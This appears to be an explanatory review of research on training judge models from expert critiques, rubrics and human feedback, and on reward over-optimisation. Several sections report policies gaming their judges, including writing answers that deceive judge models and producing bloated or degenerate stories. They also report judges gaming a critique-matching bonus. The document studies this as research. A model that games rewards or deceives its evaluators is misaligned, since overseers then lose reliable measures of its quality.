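For stories, examples worked much better when each topic had its own. Perhaps a graded story about a lighthouse helps the judge grade another lighthouse story but is little help with one set in a bakery. With two examples for each of 500 topics, every round needed 1,000 graded stories, and the run used about 5,000 in total. This run also deteriorated after about 700 steps, when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages, and the expert's scores fell sharply.

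### Why the instructions helped so little

For research plans, rubrics recovered no more than the uninstructed judge did. The difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the rubrics probably neither helped nor hurt. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models gain less from explicit guidance. Haiku 4.5 could already apply much of the expert's grading prompt, so a list of criteria may have added little.

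Qwen3-8B had more room to improve. Its rubrics raised the gain from about three points to nearly 14, but new rubrics didn't increase it further. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has optimised against a judge, changing the prompt has less and less effect on the judge's judgements.

Fine-tuning the judge on the critiques recovered at least 80% of the gap, so the critiques themselves were not the limiting factor. But the fine-tuned judges learned from thousands of critiques, while each rubric was based on ten, so the comparison doesn't show whether a prompt is a poor way to convey expert taste or whether ten critiques are too few.

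Alternatively, the judge may have interpreted its instructions correctly but been unable to carry them out. If a rubric deducts points for a predictable ending, the judge still has to recognise that an ending is predictable.

### How criteria become a reward

Other researchers have used rubrics as rewards without repeatedly collecting new critiques. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from Scale AI, describes rubrics as a middle ground between answer keys and preferences. A judge model checks each answer against criteria written for that request, and the result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. On a set of HealthBench conversations, the best version scored up to 28% higher than a model trained on a judge's simple overall grades. The rubrics also helped smaller judge models agree with human preferences.

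The usual formula is a weighted sum. If a rubric has K criteria with weights w₁ to w_K, and the judge gives an answer scores s₁ to s_K on them, then

reward = w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K

Researchers choose different scales for the individual scores. In *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, the judge scores each requirement from 1 to 5, and the program converts these scores to a range from 0 to 1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that need judgement, and a program checks those that have a definite answer. The tasks were questions about images, but this division would also suit a story, where a program can count the words and a judge can assess the ending.

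In a plain weighted sum, several small virtues can make up for a serious fault. Yu and colleagues therefore mark some criteria as essential. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Here is how this would work for two stories with an invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events follow logically (essential) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
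| The ending is surprising but fair | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No clichés | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dialogue sounds natural | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Reward with the essential criterion enforced | | 0.65 | 0 |

With the plain sum, story B has the higher reward, and training makes incoherent plots slightly more likely. When the essential criterion is enforced, story A's advantage is +0.325 and story B's is −0.325. The rubric's detail helps the judge score consistently, but the policy still receives only the total.

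Yu and colleagues point out that a judge's mistakes matter more in training than in testing. A judge that misapplies a criterion on a fixed set of answers only makes the results noisier, but if it does so consistently in training, the policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

Many projects have a model write the rubrics, but these only partly resemble experts' rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.428 with human rubrics across four tests, even after two rounds of refinement, and competing methods did worse. Training can also make a model's rubrics less like an expert's. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), reinforcement learning led a model to drop explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and add generic ones, such as accuracy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026)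 proposes training the rubric writer and the judge in turn, so that each adapts to the other.

The choice of judge matters as well as the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science questions with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out rollouts on which the judges disagreed strongly did better than any individual judge. Ye and Benton's average over three rubrics offers less protection against a judge's errors than this method, since the same model applies all three rubrics and may overlook the same faults each time.

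### Rubrics that favour expert writing

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, a researcher at Meta, announced on social media in September 2026 that "we've solved the AI slop problem". "AI slop" is a common name for fluent but poor machine-written text. The work behind the announcement teaches a judge to prefer expert writing without asking experts for critiques or scores. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) published the full results a month later in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

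They began by showing that ordinary judge models wrongly prefer machine-written text to the human original. They took computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Two leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, served as both writers and judges. In direct comparisons, the judges preferred the machine-written section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When they used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped create, the machine-written section won every time. *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar result on a small scale. Its author preferred human text to a model's rewrite in 90% of blind comparisons, while a judge model preferred the human text in 5%.

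A published section by a good author can stand in for the expert's judgement if one assumes that it is better than the model's replacement. Li and colleagues used that assumption to improve the instructions from which a model writes a rubric for each paper:

1. A model writes rubrics with the current instructions, and a judge scores the human and machine-written sections.
2. The program calculates the gap, which is the human sections' average score minus the machine-written sections' average.
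3. Another model sees the gap and the cases where the machine-written section won, and revises the instructions to widen the gap. It has to do so for reasons of real quality and not by detecting superficial signs of machine writing.
4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best instructions.

In a first trial, with eight papers for training and five for validation, the machine-written sections initially scored 4.2 points higher than the human ones on the validation papers. After five rounds, the human sections scored 2.76 points higher. The early rubrics listed everything in the paper, so introductions that retold the whole paper scored well, and authors lost points for what they had sensibly left out. Under the later rubrics, sections scored well for being selective, economical and true to their purpose.

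There is some evidence that the new rubrics measure quality and not just human authorship. Well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by only 0.37.

### What training on these rubrics achieved

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. Besides writing paper sections, the tasks included continuing stories by writers with credentials such as a Pulitzer or Nobel prize, and writing sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 judged the final results with the learned rubrics, on a scale where the human text scores 10.

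| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For paper sections, they repeated the whole process. After the first round of training, they learned a second rubric from the faults that remained, trained again, and learned a third rubric that they used only for testing. The 9.6 in the table is the lowest of the three scores below.

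| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round of training improved the model's score only on the rubric that supplied the reward. The second rubric exposed new faults, and the score on the third didn't change. After two rounds, the score on the third rubric had risen by 1.2 points. This is better evidence of progress because the model had never trained on that rubric. But Claude 5.5 Opus scored the same on it, so the trained model's narrow lead in the overall ranking comes from a rubric it had trained on.

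The second rubric also scored eight of the ten models tested higher than the human authors. Li and colleagues had developed it to find one model's faults after one round of training, and it evidently didn't work as a general measure of good writing.

The researchers compared the trained model's writing with the untrained model's in 38 blind tests. They preferred the trained model's version of sections from their own papers by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These margins are too large to be explained by chance. They found that the untrained model matched an author's style poorly and used weak similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth". However, the researchers had invented the method and knew what the rubrics rewarded, and they didn't compare the trained model with human authors or with the leading models. The tests therefore support a much weaker claim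 than Weston's, that the trained model clearly improves on a mid-sized model's usual writing.

The rubric scores also didn't reflect a visible change in style. Training raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. The trained model also wrote about half as many paragraphs as they did. Adding a reward from a program that compared such statistics with the human text lowered the average sentence length to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Earlier, without a word limit, models had written sections two or three times as long as the originals and earned higher rubric scores for it.

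Stronger judges using the learned rubrics preferred human text to machine-written text, but a weaker judge, Qwen3.5-27B, did not. With the same rubrics, it scored machine-written stories 0.55 points above human ones and machine-written Wikipedia sections 0.39 points above. Li and colleagues think a weak judge may also explain the small gain on Wikipedia articles. The same problem could have held back Ye and Benton's story experiments, where the judge was the older and much smaller Qwen3-8B. It is less likely to explain their results on research plans, where the uninstructed judge already did fairly well.

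Using published writing saves the expert's time, but it requires many good examples. There are plenty of prize-winning stories, but few detailed plans for a project's first experiment. A published text also doesn't explain its author's choices, so the model revising the rubric has to infer the reasons for them. Comparing a policy's drafts with human text can show what the drafts have in common, but not which of two drafts is better. Reinforcement learning needs that judgment, which an expert can provide by critiquing the drafts directly.

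## Fine-tuning a judge model on the expert's critiques

Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights, so the judge can learn from thousands of critiques instead of the handful in a prompt. Ye and Benton tried this on the same two tasks, stories and research plans, where rubrics had recovered about a third of the performance gap.

### Teaching the judge to write the expert's critique

In full-trace distillation, the judge learns to reproduce everything the expert writes about an answer: the critique, the reasoning about the score, and the score itself. For a prompt x, an answer y, the expert's written assessment c and the score s, training minimises

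judge loss = −log J(c | x, y) − log J(s | x, y, c)

where J is the probability that the judge gives to the expert's text. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The score takes up only a token or two, so nearly all of the training concerns the words that lead up to it. After training, the judge writes a critique of each rollout in the expert's manner and ends with a score, which becomes the reward.

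Ye and Benton fine-tuned the judge on a first batch of graded answers, trained the policy against it for a fixed number of steps, and had the expert grade new answers to update the judge. They tried batches of several sizes.

| Task and budget | Graded answers in the first batch | Added at each update | Policy steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
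| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, 80% of the gap is about 31 points on the expert's scale, compared with nearly 14 for rubrics. The heavy run used about a third as many expert samples as direct training on the expert's scores, and the ultra-light run used about a twentieth. Training on research plans used about a tenth. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge of research plans, so it perhaps had less to learn than Qwen3-8B.

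The light and ultra-light story judges did about equally well, although the light judge had three times as many critiques. The ultra-light judge went through its critiques nine times instead of three, so each judge trained on 27,000 examples, counting repeats, before the policy's training began. Repetition apparently made up for much of the missing data. Ye and Benton attribute the remaining shortfall mainly to instability in later rounds of training, which different settings might have prevented.

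A small first batch of critiques makes the judge worse. After Ye and Benton fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a few of the expert's assessments, it agreed with the expert less than the untrained judge did about which stories were better than average. Agreement recovered and then rose well above its starting level only with more examples and several passes through them. They don't explain the dip, but perhaps the judge learns the expert's phrasing before the expert's taste, and meanwhile loses some of its own way of judging. They recommend a first batch of thousands of critiques. Even the ultra-light run needed about as many expert samples before the policy's first training step as the whole rubric run used.

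### Letting the judge use its own words

Context distillation doesn't require the judge to imitate the expert's prose. It works in three steps:

1. The judge reads an answer with the expert's critique in its prompt, and writes its own critique and score.
2. A program discards any text that mentions the expert's critique.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the judge to write the remaining texts with only the answer in view.

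Training a policy on revised answers works the same way, in that a model first does the task with help and then learns to do it without help. The judge's own texts are closer to what it would normally write, and one critique can yield several. Ye and Benton used up to three per answer.

They tested two versions on stories, using as many critiques as in the ultra-light run. The first version's judge prompt contained the expert's critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. The second's contained only the critique, so the judge had to infer the score. Both versions recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as full-trace distillation with that amount of data.

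The expert's scores therefore did not noticeably help once the judge had the critiques. This would suit human experts, who may find it easier to describe what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67. However, Claude wrote its critiques knowing it would have to base a score on them, and its instructions asked for precise rankings. It might be harder for the judge to infer how good a story is from a human critique that lists strengths and faults without weighing them.

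### Scores without critiques

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the scores without the critiques. They turned Qwen3-8B into a scalar reward model by adding a layer that converts its internal representation of a story into a single number. Training reduced the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few odd scores don't dominate the loss.

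This judge had the heavy budget, with 20,000 scored stories at the start and 10,000 more at each update. The policy still over-optimised against it within 200 steps, and again after every update. Each update restored the judge's close agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories, but that agreement collapsed within a few hundred steps as the policy changed. The ultra-light judge started with about a seventh as much data but could guide the policy for 500 steps between updates.

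Wang and colleagues, who also compared judges' critiques with human ones, suggest why scores alone may be a poor guide. A score or preference doesn't show which quality decided it, so a scalar reward model has to rely on what the better answers in its data have in common. If many of them are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where these are irrelevant. A policy can then raise its score by adding more of both. A critique makes this harder because it names a specific fault, such as a story's predictable ending.

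### Was it the prose?

The result suggests that the expert's prose made the judge more robust, but training on the critiques wasn't the only difference between the two judges. The judge trained on them wrote text and reasoned before it scored, while the scalar judge scored each story immediately, using an added layer that produced a number. Ye and Benton didn't test a judge that reasons first but is trained only on scores, and they compared the judges only on stories.

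*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these differences. The expert was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which gave answers to general requests a score from 0 to 9. The judges were all Qwen3 models that gave the score as text, with no added layer. Some learned to give the score immediately. Others learned to reproduce the expert's private reasoning and then its score, after which they were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the expert's.

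On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the expert almost equally well. In policy training, the immediate judges led to severe over-optimisation, even with 14 billion weights, while a reasoning judge with four billion produced policies that the expert scored highly. Giving the immediate judges rubrics written by the expert didn't solve the problem. A score-only judge can therefore fail even without an added layer. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and concluded that access to the expert's reasoning was essential.

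However, the policies got their high scores by learning to write answers that deceive judge models. The same answers deceived GPT-4.1 in a public test, where a policy with eight billion weights beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A judge that closely copies the expert's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, and the policy can then exploit both the judge and the expert. Ye and Benton's expert was also a language model, so a high score from it doesn't rule out that the policy learned to deceive it.

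Other evidence goes against the idea that reasoning makes a judge safer to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to compare stories. They used a larger model trained on Reddit votes in place of the expert, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of stories. One kind of judge gave only a verdict. The other reasoned first and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

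The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. For example, when judge and policy both had four billion weights, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. (Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses in direct comparisons.) The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a higher rating of 542.

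Neither kind of judge in this study learned from the expert's words, because the stand-in expert gave verdicts without reasons. Raychev and colleagues also had a judge imitate another large model's reasoning, but this raised its accuracy from 60.0% to only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning on the verdicts. Imitating another model's reasoning seems to be of little use if that model's taste differs from the expert's.

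| Expert | Judge reasons first | Judge learns the expert's words | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | No | Over-optimisation within 200 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | Yes | 80% to 100% of the gap recovered |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | No | Severe over-optimisation |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | No | Failed to produce strong policies |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | High expert scores, earned by deception |
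| Model of Reddit votes | No | No | Better policies in seven of eight settings |
| Model of Reddit votes | Yes | No | More accurate judges, usually worse policies |

Reasoning before scoring doesn't seem to be enough, and the judges that learned the expert's words did best in both experiments that included them. This gives moderate support to the view that prose matters. The support isn't stronger because only Liu and colleagues compared reasoning judges with and without the expert's words, and their measure of success was open to deception. In the Reddit study, the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, and a follow-up with another stand-in expert was inconclusive.

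### Rewarding a judge for the right reasons

Unlike those experiments, three other studies used critiques written by people. In all three, every judge gives written reasons for its choice between two answers. The judges differ mainly in what their training rewards.

The usual method rewards a judge only for choosing the answer that people preferred, so when the judge guesses correctly, the reward reinforces whatever reasons it gave. Wang and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of correct choices rested on flawed critiques for most models, and 44% for one small model trained specifically as a judge. Flawed critiques almost never led to correct choices in maths, because a wrong derivation rarely leads to the right number.

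Their method, Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (RM-NLHF), adds a bonus for agreeing with the human critique:

- −1 if the judge's output breaks the required format
- 0 if it chooses the wrong answer
- 1 + λ × match if it chooses the right answer

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The match is 1 if the judge's main points overlap sufficiently with the human critic's, and 0 otherwise. A language model lists the main points of both critiques and counts those they share, and the program calculates

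F1 = 2 × shared points / (judge's points + critic's points)

The judge receives the bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. In the earlier example about the French Revolution, the human critique made one main point, that the second answer contained historical errors. If the judge's critique described both answers as accurate and preferred the first for its organisation, it would share no points with the human critique, and the reward would be only 1. If it identified the errors and also praised the organisation, its F1 would be 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, and the reward would be 1 + λ.

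The researchers tested this measure on 49 critiques they labelled by hand as sound or flawed. For comparison, they asked the same scoring models to decide directly whether each critique was sound, without seeing the human critique. The table shows how often each approach agreed with the researchers' labels.

| Scoring model | Asked directly | F1 on all points | F1 on main points |
|---|---|---|---|
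| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

They chose GPT-5-mini with main points, partly because of its low cost. It was right about 42 of the 49 critiques. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%. Even so, its advantage over asking directly is large, which suggests that the human critique contains information the scoring models couldn't easily supply themselves.

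The judge also learned to game the bonus. When the reward counted only how many of the critic's points the judge covered, the judge learned to list a great many points. F1 discourages this because unmatched points lower the score. Late in long runs, the judge started repeating the same criticism, so the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by other researchers, describes a stricter reward. It multiplies the match with the human reasons by the correctness of the choice, so a correct choice with no matching reasons gets no reward. It also rewards the judge for putting the most important reasons first. If a critic gave three reasons and the judge's first and third points match two of them, the precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, and the score is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If the judge had put its unmatched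 point first, the score would have been (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39.

### Extending the signal to data without critiques

Most preference data has no critiques. In the main RM-NLHF experiment, only 36,255 of about 164,000 pairs had them, all from HelpSteer3, the human feedback dataset described earlier. In an early test, giving the bonus on those pairs and the plain reward on the rest did worse than dropping the bonus, probably because the two rewards conflicted.

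Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would earn. It reads the request, both answers and the judge's critique, and outputs a number. On pairs without a human critique, a correct choice earns

1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

and a wrong choice still earns 0. The judge's critiques change as it trains, so MetaRM has to keep up with them. At each training step, the program first updates MetaRM on the pairs that have human critiques, and only then uses it to score the others. A version that never updated gradually became less accurate.

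When the researchers hid half of the HelpSteer3 critiques, using the updated MetaRM worked about as well as having all of them. It beat the fixed version modestly, averaging 55.5% against 54.9% on seven tests for one small judge, and 63.6% against 62.7% for another. MetaRM is itself a scalar model, so the method keeps the human critiques as text only for the pairs that have them and reduces them to a number for the rest.

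The critique bonus improved accuracy only slightly. With the same data and settings, a seven-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% on the seven tests when training rewarded only its choices, and 63.4% with the bonus. (The paper reports 64.8% overall, but its seven listed results average 63.4%.) On LitBench, the collection of story preferences, the bonus added 0.4 points.

The judge's critiques changed more than its choices. The critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on choices alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. The critiques were also more useful for revising answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs, 87.2% of the results were correct using the RM-NLHF judge's critiques, compared with 82.3% using the other judge's.

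The researchers then used each judge to train a separate policy on HelpSteer3 requests for 100 steps. Four leading models compared the two policies' answers to difficult requests. On average, they rated the answer from the policy trained with RM-NLHF better 52.3% of the time and the other policy's answer better 39.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. But the margin varied widely by comparing model, from 23 points for Gemini 3 Pro to less than six for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max.

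### Checking a critique point by point

RM-NLHF reduces each comparison to a yes or no, so a judge can't tell which of the critic's points it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep that detail. They train two helper models, which together they call MetaCritic. The first writes one to five key points that a good critique of two particular answers should contain, such as a specific calculation error in one of them. The second reads the judge's critique and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

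q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the judge's critique matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong. Its score, q, is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Omitting the incorrect point would have raised the score to 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, so the formula penalises a false statement more than an omission. A correct choice earns 1 + 0.5q, or 1.33 in this example, and a wrong choice earns 0.

The labels also help when the judge chooses the wrong answer in all eight of its attempts at a pair. Every reward is then 0, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the key points and their labels, but doesn't reveal which answer people preferred. If the revised critique leads to the right choice, it replaces the original. Its reward is 1.33 and the other seven are 0, so its advantage is about +1.17 and each of the others has about −0.17. Training then raises the probability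 of the revised critique given a prompt without the key points, which makes this a small-scale version of training on revisions.

Li and colleagues used 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference, including 6,000 pairs of stories. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted the human critiques into key points, and the first helper learned to produce such points from the request and the two answers alone. While the judge trained, this helper kept learning from both sets of data. It earned more reward when its key points led to higher scores for critiques that reached the right choice. The finished judge works without either helper.

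The researchers retrained the competing methods on their own data, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are percentages of correct choices, given as an average over seven tests and separately for LitBench stories.

| Judge's training | Qwen3-4B, seven tests | Qwen3-4B, stories | Gemma 3 12B, seven tests | Gemma 3 12B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning on human critiques | 61.4 | 60.5 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
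| GRPO, rewarding only choices | 65.9 | 63.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 65.7 | 70.3 | 69.6 |

EnGRICH led on all seven tests with both models. RM-NLHF did barely better than rewarding choices alone, and with Gemma it did slightly worse on average. That casts doubt on the gain Wang and colleagues reported, although researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

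Plain fine-tuning on human critiques, the closest counterpart here to full-trace distillation, made both models worse at judging stories. Several differences from Ye and Benton's experiments could explain this. The human critiques were brief justifications of a preference, whereas Claude's critiques in those experiments were long and detailed. Many people with different standards wrote the human critiques, and most of the answers they judged weren't stories. Full-trace distillation may therefore need long critiques from one consistent expert on the task being judged, and no experiment has yet tested it with a human as that expert.

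It is also unclear how much of EnGRICH's gain comes from the human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max both converted those critiques into key points and labelled the examples used to train the second helper, so the training may reflect some of that model's own judgement. Li and colleagues found that results improved steadily as they increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000, but more critiques also meant more processing by Qwen3.7-Max. A control in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote key points without seeing any human critique would separate its contribution from that of the critiques.

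The human critiques weren't enough on their own. When the researchers stopped updating the first helper after it had learned from the critiques, Gemma's average fell from 70.3% to 66.7%, below the 67.4% it reached without any critiques. Removing the reward for matching key points lowered the average to 68.2% and raised the share of correct choices with flawed critiques from 17% to 26%.

### From a better judge to a better policy

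Li and colleagues used the Gemma judges to train a small Qwen3 policy for 100 steps. They tested the policy on general requests (AlpacaEval 2), creative writing (ArenaHard) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Judge's training | Precise instructions | General requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| GRPO, rewarding only choices | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
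| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The EnGRICH judge produced the best policy on all three tests. In creative writing, though, a judge that had learned only which answers people preferred produced nearly two thirds of the improvement. Critiques added about two points. GPT-5.5, a language model, compared the creative-writing answers, so the result doesn't show that human readers would notice the difference.

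Policy training with the RM-NLHF and EnGRICH judges stopped after 100 steps. Ye and Benton's scalar judge sometimes took longer than that to fail, and Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the number of answers per step varies between studies. Still, 100 steps is probably too few to show whether a judge trained on human critiques can withstand a policy that keeps optimising against it.

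## When the judge model stops being a good guide, and asking the expert again

Training changes the policy at every step, and if the judge stays the same, the policy may learn to write answers that the judge scores highly but the expert doesn't. For this reason, Ye and Benton updated even their best judges, the ones fine-tuned on the expert's critiques, every few hundred steps.

### How a judge's mistakes come to favour the policy

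Take a judge that learned from critiques of the starting policy's stories.

1. Among those stories, the ones with more descriptive detail are usually better, so the judge learns to score detail highly.
2. Reinforcement learning makes detailed stories more probable. At first, the expert's scores rise along with the judge's.
3. After a few hundred steps, the policy puts a simile in every sentence. The starting policy almost never wrote like this, so no critique in the judge's training data complains about it.
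4. The judge goes on rewarding detail. Its scores keep rising while the expert's fall.

A judge overrates some unfamiliar stories and underrates others. Training makes the overrated ones more common and the underrated ones rarer, so even if the mistakes balanced out at the start, the judge ends up overrating the policy's stories on average. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a trained policy earned a high reward by stopping cars indefinitely on a motorway's on-ramp. The reward was a good guide only to normal human driving, and human drivers hardly ever do this.

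Random mistakes alone would not make the expert's scores fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a judge whose score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5, the share is 100/125, or 80%. Stories that the judge scores 20 points above the mean are then, on average, 16 points above it in quality. Quality therefore still improves, but more slowly than the judge's scores do. The expert's scores fall only if the judge is systematically wrong about the new answers, as it was about the similes.

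### What more feedback of the same kind can buy

Gao and colleagues also measured the rise and fall, with models that are now long out of date. A reward model with six billion weights played the expert. Smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion weights, learned from its choices between pairs of answers, and a policy then trained against each of them. The stand-in expert's score followed the curve

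gain = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the distance of the policy from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how much the judge's errors lower it as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and the policy is back to its starting quality when d reaches 7.4. Larger judges had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a common safeguard, only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

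Collecting more feedback before training raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a stand-in expert of 70 billion weights and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. The judges learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and each then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The best gain that the judge could deliver grew roughly in proportion to

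√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. K therefore pays off only up to about log M, and pushing the policy further risks over-optimisation. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 13%. All the comparisons were between answers from one unchanging model, so the law describes offline feedback. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when the feedback follows the policy.

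### Estimating whether the expert's score will rise

Researchers would like to know in advance whether training against a judge will please the expert. Ye and Benton derive an estimate from the way reinforcement learning changes probabilities. The expert's average score for a prompt x is

J = Σ π(y|x) R(y)

where R(y) is the expert's score for answer y and the sum runs over all possible answers. A small training step makes each answer more or less probable in proportion to the judge's advantage:

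change in π(y|x) ≈ η π(y|x) A_judge(y)

where η is the size of the step. Putting the second line into the first gives

change in J ≈ η Σ π(y|x) R(y) A_judge(y)

The sum is the average, over the policy's answers, of the expert's score times the judge's advantage. The judge's advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average from every R(y) leaves the result unchanged, and the expert's advantage can replace the expert's score. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes the effect of how widely each of them spreads its scores:

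advantage correlation = average of (A_expert × A_judge) / (σ_expert × σ_judge)

Ye and Benton calculate this for each prompt and average over prompts. Pooling the raw scores from all prompts could distort the figure if the judge tends to score some topics higher than others.

Suppose a judge model scores the four stories from the first section at 70, 75, 72 and 63.

| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Judge's score | Judge's advantage | Product |
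|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −5 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70 | +5 | 75 | +5 | 25 |
| C | 80 | +15 | 72 | +2 | 30 |
| D | 50 | −15 | 63 | −7 | 105 |

The average product is 160/4 = 40. The standard deviations are 11.2 and 4.4, so the correlation is about 0.81. The judge wrongly scores story B above story C, but it correctly gives the worst story a low score, and that story's product makes up most of the 160. With η = 0.01, one step should raise the expert's average by 0.4 points. A judge whose scores correlated perfectly with the expert's and had the same spread as this judge's would raise it by 0.49, so the correlation also gives the expected improvement as a fraction of that ideal.

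### Where the estimate goes wrong

In Ye and Benton's story experiments, a judge's correlation with the expert was useful for choosing between judges made in the same way. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies. The correlation was less reliable for comparing different kinds of judge, because prompts with worked examples could match the expert closely at the start and still fail sooner than rubrics did.

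The correlation also falls during training, and faster with judges that are easier to exploit, such as the one trained only on scores.

A positive correlation does not guarantee progress. In the later rounds of the rubric run, it was sometimes positive while the expert's scores were falling. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) had already found the same problem in reinforcement learning outside language models, where policies exploited a reward that correlated significantly with the true objective. Ye and Benton also tried a more exact estimate that uses the actual direction of the weight update. It predicted gains in the great majority of cases, even when the expert's scores were falling. Around step 560 of one run it predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

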